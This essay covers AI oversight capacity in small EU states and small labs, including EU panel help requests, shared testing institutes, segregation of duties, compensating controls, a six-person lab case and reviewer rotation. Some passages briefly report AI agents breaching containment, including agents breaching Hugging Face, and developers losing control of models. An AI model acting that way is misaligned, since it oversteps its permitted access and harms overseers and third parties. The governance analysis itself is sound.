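The office has two weeks to deal with each request once it has all the information it needs. If the office accepts a national authority's request, the Commission assigns a lead expert and two contributors. The panel's 60 members could staff 20 such teams if each served on only one, but they have other jobs, and the AI Office needs them too. When the office decides on a request, it must consider the panel's capacity and fair access for every country. A small authority with no specialists of its own may therefore have to wait for help, or go without it, when several other countries have the same problem.

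The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can still monitor the models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It had already sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

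This is a good use of the pool, since 60 specialists will think of questions that an understaffed office would miss. But the companies still supply the answers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil society groups object that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

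According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office can already commission independent evaluations with technical access to a model, for instance through the panel. If the developer refuses access, the office can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In late November the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects, including one on evaluations. The panel will be a much stronger check on developers once some of its members have run tests themselves.

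### What small member states still have to do

Small EU countries have already handed the hardest part of overseeing frontier models to the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Malta, for example, does not need a team that can test a frontier model for biological risks. The office can also supervise a product that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that it also supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

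It does need people who can inspect other AI products. National authorities are responsible for most "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Governments had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reports a deal that gives them more time by delaying the high-risk rules 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) confirms that the first major amendment to the act had come into force by early August.

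According to Uuk, member states compared their experience of market surveillance, the inspection of products already on sale, at a meeting in November. This is a sensible way for small authorities to learn from larger ones, but it gives little indication of whether they are ready to enforce the high-risk rules, which they have not yet had to do. The delay will help only the authorities that use it to hire and train people.

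Suppose a Maltese company builds a medical tool on an American developer's model, and the tool starts giving dangerous advice. Malta's authority can see the harm but may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in the tool or the model. The AI Office can demand documents about the model but may not know that patients are being harmed. The AI Act partly closes this gap, which resembles the one at ABLV, by letting the Maltese authority ask the AI Office for information about the model that it can't get itself. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

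The arrangement also moves the shortage to Brussels, where the AI Office has had trouble hiring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A small state that gives up a job it could not do is better off only if the body that takes it over has the staff to do it.

### Institutes that test together

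Government AI institutes have also pooled some of their work as equals, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States and Kenya. Each institute keeps its own staff and budget, much as the Pacific audit offices do, and the network has no power over developers.

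In 2025 Singapore led a joint test of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Participating institutes provided people who could judge answers in their own languages and check an AI system's grades. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, which testing only in English would have missed. A single institute would have struggled to find speakers of all ten languages.

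The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since written its first shared guidance for third-party evaluators, which it discussed in Seoul in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gives practical advice on choosing tests, getting a model to perform at its best and finding errors in the results. France's institute has added that evaluators with few resources should first settle which decision the test will inform, then run quick tests and go deeper only where those find something.

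But so far the shared guidance helps newcomers only with automated tests that someone else has already written. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a user do harm, and tests of AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. These need more skill, and agents caused the most serious incidents of 2026.

### Relying on one set of judgments

If every country borrows experts from the same pool, one mistake can affect all of them. Pacific courts already share judges, with 31 current and former New Zealand judges holding 50 posts between them. AI panels also overlap somewhat. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, sits on the EU's panel and co-chairs the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In September the UN panel published a brief on the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and announced it in *Key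 Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Less than three weeks later, the EU's panel discussed loss-of-control incidents.

One shared member among so many hardly matters. It would matter more if both panels relied on the same few studies and on whatever the companies chose to disclose, because a government that consulted both could mistake one body of evidence for two.

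Whether countries would find more faults separately than by pooling their experts depends on whether they would look in the same places. Suppose ten small institutes each find 30% of a model's dangerous faults, while a pooled team finds 80%. If the ten search in unrelated ways, together they miss only about 3% of the faults, compared with the pooled team's 20%. But if all ten use the same public tests, and half of the faults never show up in those tests, together they miss at least half, far more than the pooled team.

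Small institutes are probably closer to the second case. The network expects new evaluators to start with automated tests, and its guidance is for people using existing tests. Keeping these institutes apart would preserve very little variety, because using the same tests would still lead to correlated errors. Correlated error is a real danger, but it is a weak reason for most small countries to work alone.

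The network wants evaluators to score answers by the same criteria so that they can compare results, but any flaw in those criteria will affect every institute that uses them. That is a reason for institutes in the pool to make some judgments separately. The network also recommends varied test questions. Each institute could run the common tests and then add a few of its own that it keeps secret.

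The EU could do something similar with its panel. Three of the panel's 60 experts currently handle each task, including requests for help from countries. For a serious decision such as withdrawing a model, the Commission could appoint two teams that don't confer until both have reported. The panel could also publish dissenting opinions, as many appeal courts do. Issuing an alert takes 31 experts, and a national authority ought to know if half the panel wanted one.

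## Dividing incompatible duties, and safeguards when they cannot be divided

Even a small institute or company that borrows experts from abroad seldom has enough people to give every job to a different person, so it still has to decide which jobs one person can safely combine.

Accountants have long dealt with this problem, because a clerk who both pays the bills and keeps the books can steal money and hide the theft. Their usual answer is segregation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no one person performs all four functions for the same action: authorising it, carrying it out, recording it, and checking the record against what happened.

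Four functions make six pairs, and each pair causes a different problem when one person holds both.

| Functions combined | What can go wrong | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise and carry out | One person acts without anyone's agreement | An engineer decides to switch off a safeguard and does it |
| Carry out and record | The person can hide what they did | The engineer who can copy the model also keeps the log of copies |
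| Carry out and review | The person misses or excuses their own mistakes | The designer of a safeguard tests it |
| Authorise and record | The person can make a decision look better than it was | A founder approves a release and writes up the reasons afterwards |
| Authorise and review | The person defends their own decision | The executive who approved a model judges whether an incident shows it was unsafe |
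| Record and review | The person misses gaps in their own records | The keeper of the incident log checks whether the log is complete |

Honest mistakes are probably far more common than sabotage in AI safety work, so a small lab should usually start by having someone other than the person who did the work review it. When staff are honest, letting them review their own work is riskier than letting them keep the records of it, because someone who tests a safeguard she designed tends to miss the same problems again. If someone is dishonest, the most dangerous combination is doing the work and keeping the records, because that person can steal money or a model and then hide the evidence.

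With only two people, one can carry out an action while the other authorises, records and reviews it. This separates the three pairs of duties that involve carrying out the action. Nobody checks the second person, but she can't do much harm without her colleague's help.

GAO, Congress's auditor, sets the rules for dividing duties within federal agencies, including NIST, which houses the government's AI testing centre. The latest version, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), took effect with fiscal year 2026. Under it, managers should consider separating authority, custody and accounting. Custody means holding the asset. An AI developer's main asset is the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

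If an agency has too few people to separate these duties, GAO requires its managers to design other controls that reduce the same risk. It doesn't accept cost alone as a reason to omit controls. For small organisations, it suggests measures such as adding a review to the most important processes, checking randomly chosen transactions against their supporting documents, and periodically counting assets. A small AI lab could similarly reread a random sample of its test results and list every account that can copy the weights. GAO also thinks small organisations have some advantages, because their managers see more of the work and talk to staff directly.

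### Fraud in small organisations

The best figures on undivided duties come from research on fraud. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000.

Small organisations do not reliably lose more per fraud. In the 2026 edition the median loss was $126,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and $123,000 at those with 10,000 or more. The gap was much bigger in the 2018 edition, where the median was $200,000 for organisations with fewer than 100 employees and $104,000 for all larger ones (Journal of Accountancy, 2018), but there was no gap in the edition before that. A loss of $126,000 still does far more damage to a company of ten people than to one of 10,000.

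The kinds of fraud differ more consistently. In the 2008 edition, more than a quarter of small-business frauds involved tampering with cheques. Claims Journal (2008) describes this as common where a company has not separated the duties for paying out cash. Security Magazine reported that in the 2020 edition, cheque and payment tampering was four times as likely in small organisations, and billing and payroll fraud twice as likely. This pattern is consistent with undivided duties giving people the opportunity for fraud, though small firms also differ from large ones in other ways.

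More than half of the frauds in the 2026 edition happened because the organisation lacked a control or someone overrode one. Organisations that used surprise audits, management reviews or automated data monitoring lost around half as much as those that didn't, and found frauds in around half the time. Small businesses were far less likely than large ones to have any of the 18 controls that the 2018 edition tracked.

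These figures cover only frauds that someone found and an examiner chose to describe, and ACFE does not present them as representative of all fraud. Companies that run surprise audits are probably better managed in other ways, so the audits may account for only part of the difference.

The bigger difficulty for AI is that a tester can overlook a dangerous ability without knowing there is anything to find, whereas a thief knows what she is hiding. Stolen money also leaves a discrepancy in the accounts, yet the typical fraud still lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and a developer may release several models in that time. The fraud figures are therefore reasonable evidence that dividing duties makes concealment harder, but weak evidence about how many dangerous models it would stop.

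### Six tasks in a release

Releasing an AI model involves at least six tasks that a developer could give to different people.

| Task | Function | Who should not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model and build its safeguards | Carry out | – |
| Design the tests | Review | Anyone who built what the tests examine |
| Run the tests | Review and record | Anyone who gains from a good score |
| Interpret the results | Review | The builders, and whoever approves the release |
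| Approve the release | Authorise | Anyone whose pay or funding depends on the launch date |
| Log incidents | Record | Anyone whose work an incident would discredit |

Reviewing bookkeeping is fairly mechanical, because the reviewer checks whether the money in the bank matches the ledger. Reviewing an AI model involves three tasks that each require a good deal of judgment. The person who designs the tests decides where to look for danger, the person who runs them decides how hard to push the model, and the person who interprets the results decides how bad a result must be to raise concern. If a model completes 12 of 100 steps towards a cyberattack, one interpreter may conclude that it failed to attack, while another may treat the result as a warning.

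A developer that can give only one of the three tasks (designing a test, running it and interpreting the results) to a different person should probably choose the interpretation. A poorly designed test stays on file, where a later reviewer can criticise it. But few people will go back to the transcripts once one person has designed the test, run it and summarised the results in a sentence.

Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets out who should be responsible for what, though at a higher level. Under it, developers of the most capable models assign four responsibilities. A company is presumed to comply if it follows the arrangements below, which are simpler for small and medium-sized firms.

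| Responsibility | What it involves | Standard arrangement | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent body | One board member may take the main responsibility |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | The same |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work and checking it | An executive with no responsibility for research or products | At least one executive |
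| Assurance | Telling the board whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | The board periodically assesses the processes itself |

Giving risk ownership to the executives who build the models makes sense because they can change the models. The standard arrangement has someone else monitor those executives. The version for smaller firms does not repeat this separation, so a small company could apparently let its head of research monitor the risks of her own research. Its board would also end up assessing processes that it already oversees, and two people could fill all four roles.

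This is a large concession, because a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. The code limits the concession somewhat by requiring that the arrangements suit the model's risks, so a tiny firm with a very capable model couldn't safely rely on the minimum. Measure 8.1 also doesn't specify who designs, runs and interprets the tests, so a company could fill all four roles properly and still let the engineer who built a safeguard decide how to test it.

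### What makes a substitute work

A compensating control is a safeguard that reduces the risk left when an organization cannot apply a standard safeguard, such as segregation of duties. It can be preventive, like a second password that someone else must enter before anyone can move a model's weights off-site, or detective, like an outsider's check of the access log a week later.

GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they usually cost less than repairing the damage. If managers can't put a necessary preventive control in place, they should make the detective controls stronger and faster. Fast detection is valuable when a developer runs an AI model on its own computers, because the developer can withdraw the model the day someone finds a problem. But a check after release is nearly useless if the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download,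 because nobody can recall them.

A valid compensating control has to meet four conditions.

When duties cannot be divided, the substitute control must address the same risk that dividing them would have reduced. Suppose a lab has one person who both designs a safeguard and tests it. Making her logs impossible to alter would keep the record of her tests accurate, but it would not reveal attacks she failed to consider. The lab needs someone else to think of those.

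Someone without a conflict of interest must perform the check. That person also needs the authority and skill to object, which rules out a junior employee whose pay depends on the person she is checking. The engineers who acted for the regulator at Boeing knew this problem well.

The check must leave a record, so that a third person can tell whether it took place and see its result. Nobody can later review a conversation in the corridor, even though it may be more useful than a form.

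Finally, someone must test the control itself. GAO distinguishes three ways a control can fail. It may be designed so that it would not reduce the risk even if everyone followed it. The organisation may never have put it into practice. Or people may apply it late, inconsistently or without the competence it requires. Auditors of federal computer systems check for all three with GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire*. A lab can run a simpler test by planting an error and seeing whether anyone notices.

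### The main kinds of substitute

**Records that the actor can't alter** help when the same engineer controls a system and keeps its logs. The simplest method is to send each entry automatically to storage that the engineer can't reach. A lab can also link the entries with a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of text and that changes if anyone changes the text. Each new hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

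hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Rewriting an old entry changes its hash and every later hash. The lab can email the latest hash to an outsider every evening, so that the outsider can prove it if the lab later rewrites that day's log. However, an engineer who controls what goes into the log can still leave something out.

**Sampling by an outsider** works well against habits and badly against single errors. If a fraction p of the records in a large set are wrong, and the outsider checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong record is:

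1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an AI system has graded thousands of a model's answers and got 10% of the grades wrong. An outsider who checks 20 of them at random has an 88% chance of finding a mistake. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%, and she would need to check 299 for a 95% chance. A random sample may miss a single answer that gives working instructions for a weapon, so the outsider should also read all the borderline answers.

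**Dual approval** requires two people to agree before an action can go ahead. It is best kept for a few irreversible actions, such as publishing weights, deleting logs or giving a new person full access to the model. If a lab requires two signatures for every code change, the signers will soon approve changes without reading them.

**Criteria fixed in advance** stop the person interpreting the results from changing the threshold after seeing them. Before testing, the lab writes down what it is measuring and which result would delay the release, and sends this to someone outside the lab. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start. Evaluators often have good reasons to adjust a test partway through, for example when the model misunderstood the instructions. The network asks them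 to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

Testers need to record every attempt because reporting only the best result makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. Suppose such a model has a 30% chance of passing a test under any one reasonable choice of settings. If a tester tries three choices and reports only the best outcome, the chance that the model passes rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, assuming the outcomes are independent. She may do this while sincerely believing that she picked the right settings.

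In a **board review**, people who did not do the work examine the decision. Its value depends on who sits on the board. The directors of a young company are often its founders and investors, who may want the launch even more than the staff do, and they usually see only what the founder shows them. A director who can contact the safety specialists without the founder's permission is a better safeguard than a committee that only reads presentations.

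**Enforced absence** is an old banking practice in which employees must take an unbroken holiday while someone else does their job. A fraud that needs daily attention tends to come to light while they are away. ACFE lists refusal to take vacations among the warning signs with the highest median losses, at $250,000, although this doesn't prove that holidays would have prevented those losses. In a safety team, the practice is more likely to reveal innocent omissions. For example, a colleague who tries to repeat a test from someone's notes may find that some steps were never written down.

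**Protected reporting channels** let people raise a concern without going through the person it is about. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the 2026 edition, almost three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and vendors, so a lab should give its users and contractors a way to report problems too.

The EU code recommends internal reporting channels that people use, and anonymous surveys about whether staff feel able to speak up. Neither works in a company of six, where everyone would recognise who had written what. A small lab needs a channel outside the company, to an independent director or a regulator. The code's drafters also wanted the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports, because they considered the existing legal protection for whistleblowers incomplete.

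### A lab with six people

Suppose a lab employs a founder, a research lead, a training engineer, an infrastructure engineer and two safety specialists. One specialist, Ruth, built the model's safeguards. The other, Karim, knows how to test models for dangerous abilities. The board has one member who owns no shares and does not work for the company. The lab releases a new model version four times a year. Until now, whoever was free has taken on each duty.

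| Task | Who does it now | Clash | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Research lead and training engineer | None | No change |
| Build the safeguards | Ruth | None | No change |
| Design the tests | Ruth | **Yes:** she tests her own safeguards | Karim |
| Run the tests | Karim | None | Infrastructure engineer |
| Interpret the results | Ruth | **Yes:** she judges her own safeguards | Karim |
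| Approve the release | Founder | **Yes:** he is raising money on the strength of the launch | Founder and independent board member |
| Control access and keep the logs | Infrastructure engineer | **Yes:** he could hide his own actions | No change |
| Log incidents | Ruth | **Yes:** incidents may show that her safeguards failed | No good choice |

Moving the tests from Ruth to Karim takes almost no extra effort and removes the worst conflict, but it creates a smaller one because Karim now interprets tests he designed. The infrastructure engineer can run them, so at least a second person sees the raw results.

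Nobody in the lab is well placed to keep the incident log. The research lead and the engineers built or ran the model, Ruth built the safeguards, Karim cleared the model and the founder approved it, so any serious incident will embarrass one of them. Ruth may as well keep the log, as long as every report also goes straight to the independent board member. She can repair the safeguards fastest.

The lab then hires a part-time outside reviewer and adds seven compensating controls. The hours are rough guesses for each release.

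| Control | Problem it addresses | Lab's hours | Outside hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the pass marks to the reviewer before testing | Karim interprets his own tests | 6 | 2 |
| Have the reviewer reread 60 transcripts | Karim interprets his own tests | 2 | 12 |
| Have the reviewer add a short test of their own | Ruth and Karim may share blind spots | 4 | 16 |
| Copy the logs automatically to outside storage | The engineer keeps logs of his own actions | 2 | 1 |
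| Require the board member's approval too | The founder needs the launch | 3 | 5 |
| Copy incident reports to the board member | Everyone has a stake in the log | 1 | 3 |
| Have Ruth repeat some of Karim's ability tests while he is on leave | Only Karim knows how they work | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **26** | **39** |

Over four releases, the lab would spend 104 hours, about 3% of its two specialists' combined annual hours, plus perhaps a one-time 16 hours to set up the log copies. The reviewer would work 124 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost about $25,000 a year, which a company with the money to train a model can afford.

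If the lab can't pay for all seven, it should keep the reviewer's own test and the board member's approval. The test is the only control on the list that looks for dangers in new places, and the approval is the only one that can stop a release.

A good deal of risk remains. By checking 60 transcripts, the reviewer has a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong grade if 5% of the grades are wrong, but only a 45% chance if 1% are. The infrastructure engineer could still keep something out of the logs before the copy leaves the building. The board member may like the founder and find it hard to say no.

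The largest remaining risk is a danger that nobody tested for. Suppose Karim's tests miss 30% of the model's dangerous faults and the reviewer's short test catches a third of those. One dangerous fault in five still gets through. The pass marks, log copies and signatures don't change that, because they only help keep the results honest. That might be tolerable for a model that drafts legal letters, but six people and a part-time reviewer aren't enough for one that might help someone make a pathogen. The lab should hold the release of such a model until a team with the right specialists has tested it.

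### Which tests to run first

Karim can't test for everything, so he also has to decide how to use his time. Tests of AI agents have become expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model, testing nine models on nine sets of tasks. A single run of GAIA, a widely used set of tasks, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model.

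According to AISI, France's AI institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with quick tests and to ask which results would change the next step. If the founder would release the model whatever the score, the test wastes Karim's time, and the founder's disregard for the results is a more serious problem for the lab than its testing budget.

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain how to choose among tests that impose different burdens. Several of them work for the EU's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. EU law requires a regulator's demands to be proportionate, and the paper turns this requirement into three questions: whether the test provides enough information about the risk, whether a less burdensome test would provide as much, and whether the burden is reasonable given what the test would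 reveal.

Three sets of tests measure whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could, because real attackers get no such hint. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and seems to be the most expensive of the three. A regulator could ask for HonestCyberEval first, and for the others only if the model does well on it or something else suggests a higher risk.

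This is a good plan for a lab like Karim's, but a model can fail an easy test because the tester prompted it badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who don't work to bring out a model's abilities may seriously underestimate them. A badly run easy test would then end the search when more testing was needed. The network also advises against tests so easy that all the leading models score near the top, since these no longer distinguish between models.

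Whoever decides to stop after the basic test is in effect approving that part of the release. The lab should therefore specify when further testing is required in the pass marks it sends to the reviewer. Otherwise, a tired tester or a founder in a hurry can end testing early and claim that the amount of testing was proportionate.

Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of a test against the developer's size, but also consider how far the developer's constraints are "self-inflicted". For example, a six-person lab can fairly say that it has only two safety specialists, but not that it has only four days for testing if it chose the launch date.

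AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports the institutes' agreement that evaluators should check the quality of their results even when resources are limited, for example by analysing transcripts. If an AI system grades the answers, the institutes want people to compare a representative sample of its grades with their own. These checks cost little compared with running the tests again, because the transcripts already exist. An outsider who reads the transcripts can find wrong grades and broken tests, but can't learn how the model would have responded to better questions.

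A small lab can also use tests designed by others, so that the people who build a safeguard have less say in how it is attacked. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes tests developed by governments, government contractors, grant-funded third parties and AI companies. It also recommends public tools and help in matching outside evaluators with companies. Both would suit Karim, who could then spend his limited time on whatever is unusual about his lab's model.

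### When checks turn into paperwork

A common complaint about rules like these is that small teams respond by producing documents. The second approver signs because the first one did, the pass marks are so vague that any score meets them, and specialists spend time describing how they would attack the model when they could be attacking it. People at start-ups tend to add that six colleagues who share a room already know what everyone is doing.

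They have a point, and GAO's remarks about direct contact between managers and staff support it. In a small team, arguing over lunch may well improve safety more than filling in a form. But people who work in the same room also share assumptions and want the company to survive, and the officials in small states who avoided criticising one another were in close contact too.

The complaint applies to some controls much more than to others. Of the 65 hours in the six-person lab's plan, about 15 are for pass marks, log copies and incident reports, which are useless if nobody reads them. The other 50 are for people to reread transcripts, run tests or decide whether to approve a release. A lab that wants to cut paperwork can greatly shorten its documents without losing any of those 50 hours.

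It can also find out whether its checks work. The board member could ask Karim to slip three wrongly graded answers into the sample that the reviewer rereads. A reviewer who skims and notices one error in five would catch all three less than 1% of the time. One who reads carefully and notices nine in ten would catch all three about 73% of the time. Catching all three is therefore strong evidence of careful reading, but missing one doesn't show much either way. Repeating the exercise at each release would soon show which kind of reader the reviewer is.

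A lab should also look at what its checks have changed. If the second approver has agreed to 20 releases in a row without asking for another test, either the lab's work is very good or she isn't checking it properly. Asking her what evidence would have made her refuse the last release would probably show which.

### A founder who overrides everything

All of these controls depend on the people in charge respecting them. GAO uses the term "management override" for when a manager bypasses controls that apply to everyone else. Dividing duties makes this harder but can't prevent it, because two people can always collude. ACFE reports a median loss of $324,000 for frauds involving three or more people, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person.

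Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds in the 2026 edition, but the median loss they caused was $475,000, more than nine times the figure for ordinary employees. Part of the difference is that they have access to more money, but they can also tell a bookkeeper to make an exception.

The founder of the six-person lab could do something similar without being dishonest. He may be convinced that Karim is too cautious and that a competitor will launch first. In an afternoon, he can lower the pass mark, end the reviewer's contract and, if he controls enough votes, replace the board member. Each decision may look reasonable on its own.

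A sensible lab would let the founder overrule his specialists, since they will sometimes be wrong and someone has to decide, but it can require him to do so openly. For example, it might let him release a model against their advice only after he has written down his reasons, sent them to the board member and the reviewer, and waited three days. This is a small burden for an honest founder, and it makes one who knows his reasons are weak put them in writing to people who can question him before the release.

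The rule works better if the founder can't quietly cancel it. The board member could have a fixed term, and the reviewer could have a one-year contract, paid in advance. The outside copies of the logs could sit in an account that the reviewer controls. Investors could insist on these terms when they put in money, since that is usually when a founder is most willing to accept them. But if he owns most of the company and needs no new money, nobody inside it can hold him to these terms.

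The remaining pressure comes from the staff and the law. Under the EU code, a developer with a healthy attitude to risk does not retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities and have good reason to believe what they report. Ruth and Karim also have some power because people with their expertise are scarce. If either resigns, the founder loses half of his safety expertise and may need months to replace it. But he also loses someone who understood the danger and could object, and he can release the model the next day unless that person tells a regulator what they know.

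## Rotation, fixed terms and cooling-off periods

In the late Middle Ages, many cities in northern and central Italy hired an outsider, called the podestà, to govern them because he had no part in the feuds between local families. According to MuseoTorino, an online museum of Turin's history, he served for six months or a year and then moved with his staff to a post in another city.

Loss (2023) explains in *Studying Corruption and Anticorruption in a Late Medieval Commune* that, under Bologna's statutes of 1250–1267, the city's councils chose a foreigner who brought his own judges, notaries and officers. Officers could be fined for dining with private citizens. They couldn't hold two posts at once, and after leaving one they had to wait six months to three years, depending on the post, before taking office again.

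When his term ended, the podestà faced an audit called the sindacato. At least three elected auditors examined his spending, his use of city property and how he had run the courts. The earliest known audit in Bologna took place in 1195, the year citizens chased a corrupt podestà through the streets and pulled out his teeth. In 1289 another podestà refused the audit, and a crowd nearly stoned him to death. The auditors then examined his staff and cleared them.

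Being an outsider protected the podestà from local families, but not from whoever controlled the audit. In 1288 Bologna's ruling party, which represented the guilds, replaced the committee of auditors with a single judge who had ties to the party. Loss reads this as a veiled threat to officers who might act against the party's interests. By 1335 the audit had disappeared from the city's statutes. Geltner's *Fighting Corruption in the Italian City-State* (2017) calls Perugia's audits "inherently biased, often slow and ineffectual".

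The podestà had some reason to build a reputation for governing fairly, because his next job came from a different city. AI evaluators lack this advantage, since their next job may come from the developer they have just reviewed.

### Four devices and the threats they address

Bologna combined several devices that people now tend to lump together as "rotation".

| Device | Threat it mainly reduces | What it leaves in place |
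|---|---|---|
| Rotating the individual | Familiarity, and self-review, because a successor sees the earlier work | The organisation's wish to keep its client, and its habits |
| Rotating the firm | The firm's self-interest in keeping the client | The new firm's ignorance of the client |
| Limiting terms | Intimidation, and self-interest in being reappointed | Hopes for the next job |
| Barring moves between reviewer and reviewed | Self-interest in a future job, or loyalty to a past one | Friendships and shared methods |

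An institute can keep its testers from becoming too familiar with a developer by moving them to a new one every two years. But rotation doesn't address the hope of a job with a developer they have tested if they can join it the day after leaving the institute.

A fixed term protects a reviewer only if nobody can cut it short. The White House cut short the term of one CAISSI director after four days. A fixed term also protects a reviewer much less if she can be reappointed, because she then has a reason to please whoever makes that decision. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel serve renewable two-year terms, so they have this problem in a mild form.

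### A bribery game with changing officials

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of staff in posts vulnerable to corruption. There was little evidence that this would work, so the economist Klaus Abbink tested it in a laboratory in Bonn. His working paper *Staff Rotation* (1999; final version 2004) compares officials who always dealt with the same firm to officials who got a new one each round.

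The participants were mostly students. Half played firms and half played officials, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the game's currency. If she accepted, she received three times that amount, and both players ran a 0.3% risk of losing everything they had earned. She then chose between an honest option, which gave each of them 36 talers, and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

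An official who accepts a bribe of six talers, which is worth 18 to her, ends the round with 48 talers if she does what the firm wants and 54 if she chooses the honest option. A selfish official would therefore take the bribe and choose the honest option anyway, unless she expected more bribes from the firm later. Rotation removes that expectation.

When firms and officials stayed in fixed pairs, firms offered an average of 2.93 talers a round and officials chose the harmful option in 43.3% of rounds. With rotation, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and harmful choices fell to 14.3%. Officials turned down bribes about as often as they did in fixed pairs, but they were less likely to deliver what the firm had paid for.

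Later experiments support rotation's effect on officials more clearly than its effect on firms. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, players in both countries who took bribes from strangers were less likely to return the favour than those who took them from a regular partner.

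In Abbink's experiment, each firm rotated among only three officials, so it met the same one every third round on average. The firms didn't know this, because the game was anonymous and Abbink had not told the players how small the groups were. A developer that dealt with the same three evaluators in turn would recognise each of them and could resume an old understanding. Rotation within a tiny pool should therefore work less well than the experiment suggests. Abbink also left out the cost of training officials for new posts, which he expected to be substantial.

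### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge in auditing

Accounting offers evidence from real reviewers that includes some of those costs. China requires listed companies to change their audit partners every five years. These are the senior accountants who sign the audits and are responsible for them. Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* used unusual Chinese data on the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts.

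According to the accountants' association ACCA (2018), auditors required corrections in 66% of cases in years unaffected by rotation. The figure was 75% in a new partner's first year, as one would expect when someone new examines the accounts. It was even higher, at 77%, in the departing partner's last year, probably because the partner knew a colleague would soon read the files. Nearly twice as many corrections lowered profits as raised them, and those that lowered profits did so by an average of 16.2%.

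*Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) also found better audits among 273 Chinese companies in the three years after a change of partner. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Zhang, one of the three researchers behind the corrections data, says personal relationships are important in Chinese business and can turn a long audit engagement into collusion.

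Italy has long required companies to change the whole audit firm. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. New auditors charged less at first, but then raised their fees abnormally, by more than the initial discount. Cameran and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence didn't support compulsory rotation.

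In a second Italian study, however, Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that audits were best in the last of an auditor's three terms, as Zanella reports in an article for Bocconi University. Each term lasted three years, and auditors could be reappointed twice. The researchers' explanation is that a firm that can't be reappointed no longer has to please the client.

Both studies found that auditors do worse in their early years with a company. If this is because they don't yet know the company, terms should be long. If it is because they want another contract, a single non-renewable term would help, even a fairly short one. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, which favours one longish term over several short ones.

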